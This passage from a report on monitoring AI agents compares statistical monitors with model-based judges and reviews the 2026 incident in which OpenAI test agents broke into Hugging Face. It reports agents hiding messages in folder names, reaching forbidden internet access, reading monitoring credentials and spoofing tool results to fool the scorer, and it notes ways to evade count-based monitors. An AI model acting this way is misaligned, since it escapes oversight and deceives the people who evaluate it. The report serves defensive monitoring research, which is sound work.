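The Markov monitor's lead is too large to be chance, even with so few runs. But the comparison favours it because it tracks risk using the same rules that define a violation. Those rules are based on tools and files, not on what an email contains. If an agent removed every personal detail before sending a summary, the run would still count as a violation, and a judge that correctly approved the email would be marked wrong. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate.

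Task type alone also predicts most outcomes. Across all 357 runs in the study, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs and only 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling run before it started would catch 180 of 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of 171 safe runs (12%). The Markov monitor did no better, so the test provides little evidence that following the sequence improves detection.

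The runs were also simulated, and more than half ended in a violation. If only 1% of real runs ended in one, the same error rates would give a precision of about 7%.

The judge's results show that a second stage could do much worse than the assumed 80% and 5%. If the second stage kept 53% of the real alerts and 38% of the false ones, 68 real alerts and 743 false ones would remain from the 3σ first pass, and precision would rise only from 6% to 8%. A stronger model that reads the whole session should do better than one that sees a step at a time, though the extra context in this test also increased the share of safe runs flagged.

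### Warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes an unusually detailed record of what its monitoring detected. Much of that record concerns Artifactory, an internal store of software packages that the agents used as a message board and as a route to the internet.

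| Date | Signal | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, which probes a network for open connections | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, and monitoring raised an alert | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, and tests resumed on 7 July |
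| 11–13 July | No alert listed | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual identity-related calls | Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later |

The three alerts came from network activity, an outage and unusual calls, so none of them seems to have required reading the agents' text. The first came two weeks before the break-in. The staff who investigated it found the message board and linked it to the test, so the failure was in the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

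This does not show that a z-score rule would have worked. OpenAI does not explain which rules produced the alerts or how many other alerts its staff received. Port sweeps may be common in a test of hacking skills, and if most such alerts were harmless, staff could easily have dismissed this one.

The delay on 19 July gave agents more time to read stored secrets. They had read 956 of them, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, before staff began stopping the test.

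OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, not of agents in research tests. It has since extended this monitoring, and claims that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, on some of the recorded runs. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Both claims are retrospective, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rates for either. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, contributed staff to an outside investigation, but its agreed scope did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

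OpenAI also now expects on-call teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the test on 27 June, but it could also stop a lot of legitimate work if the monitor's precision is low.

### Many agents and altered records

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over roughly five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The average is fewer than 60 per agent, which might not stand out in any one agent's count. It would probably have been more useful to count new folders in the shared store the agents used. The store was meant for downloading packages, but the agents wrote messages there as folder names, so the number of new folders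 should have jumped.

Arora told The Indian Express that none of the agents looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong, because OpenAI's auto-review, which uses a model to read what agents are doing, flagged dangerous actions in every run it checked. Individual agents may still have looked normal under a rule that only counts actions.

Run length could have helped to choose which agents' text to read. OpenAI found that an agent could be more likely to join the message board when its task was harder and it reasoned more. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A first pass could have selected the longest unsolved runs without reading any text.

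Arora also said that about one in five agents had tried to tamper with their own records. The investigators reported more precisely that at least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering and that about 7% of some 1,300 transcripts contained altered tool results. In one test of the technique, a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused instead returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues saw were small tests like this, aimed at misleading the automated scorer rather than people.

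OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors read. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors read a different record.

The investigation also shows the limits of using a language model to review content. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their automated search for altered results missed several cases, including one by the agent that started the main message board.

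### The case for and against simple statistics

The usual argument for counting is that it takes little computation. The 1,000 customer-records agents make about 3.17 million tool calls a day. The judge in Dhodapkar and Pishori's test took 588 milliseconds per step, so checking every call would take 518 hours of processing a day. Checking only the 2,074 alerts from a 3σ first pass would take under 14 hours, even with 40 calls in each window. If the monitor only counted, people would need 691 hours to investigate the same alerts. Counting alone works best on faults such as loops and floods of tool calls, which AWS lists among the problems that anomaly detection catches quickly.

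A count is also easy to explain. Anyone can check in the log that an agent made 38 calls instead of the usual 20, but nobody outside Google can check how its system arrived at 95%. The count explains only why the alert fired, so an analyst still has to work out whether the agent was handling a product recall or helping a thief. An accurate written summary of the session can save much of that work.

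Counting an agent's actions does not depend on what the agent writes. An agent, or an attacker whose instructions it has read, may produce text that persuades a language model reviewing the session that harmful activity is innocent. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident printed misleading output to fool the scorer. Such text cannot change the number of calls in a log kept outside the agent's control. The protection is only partial, because the agent can still keep that number low by working slowly or sharing the task with other agents.

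AWS advises that tracking response times and error rates is necessary but not sufficient, because subtle drift first appears in an agent's behaviour. Its examples include changes in reasoning patterns, tool choice, how often the agent passes work to a person, and output quality. Simple monitors can detect some of these changes by counting tool choices and handovers, but assessing reasoning and output quality requires reviewing the content.

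Statistical monitors are poorly suited to catching a single harmful action. Reading every outgoing email would reveal that the agent had sent a record to the wrong person, but a review that runs after the event, as Google's does, would find the mistake only after the record had gone. To prevent the mistake, the policy layer or a person has to check the email before it is sent.
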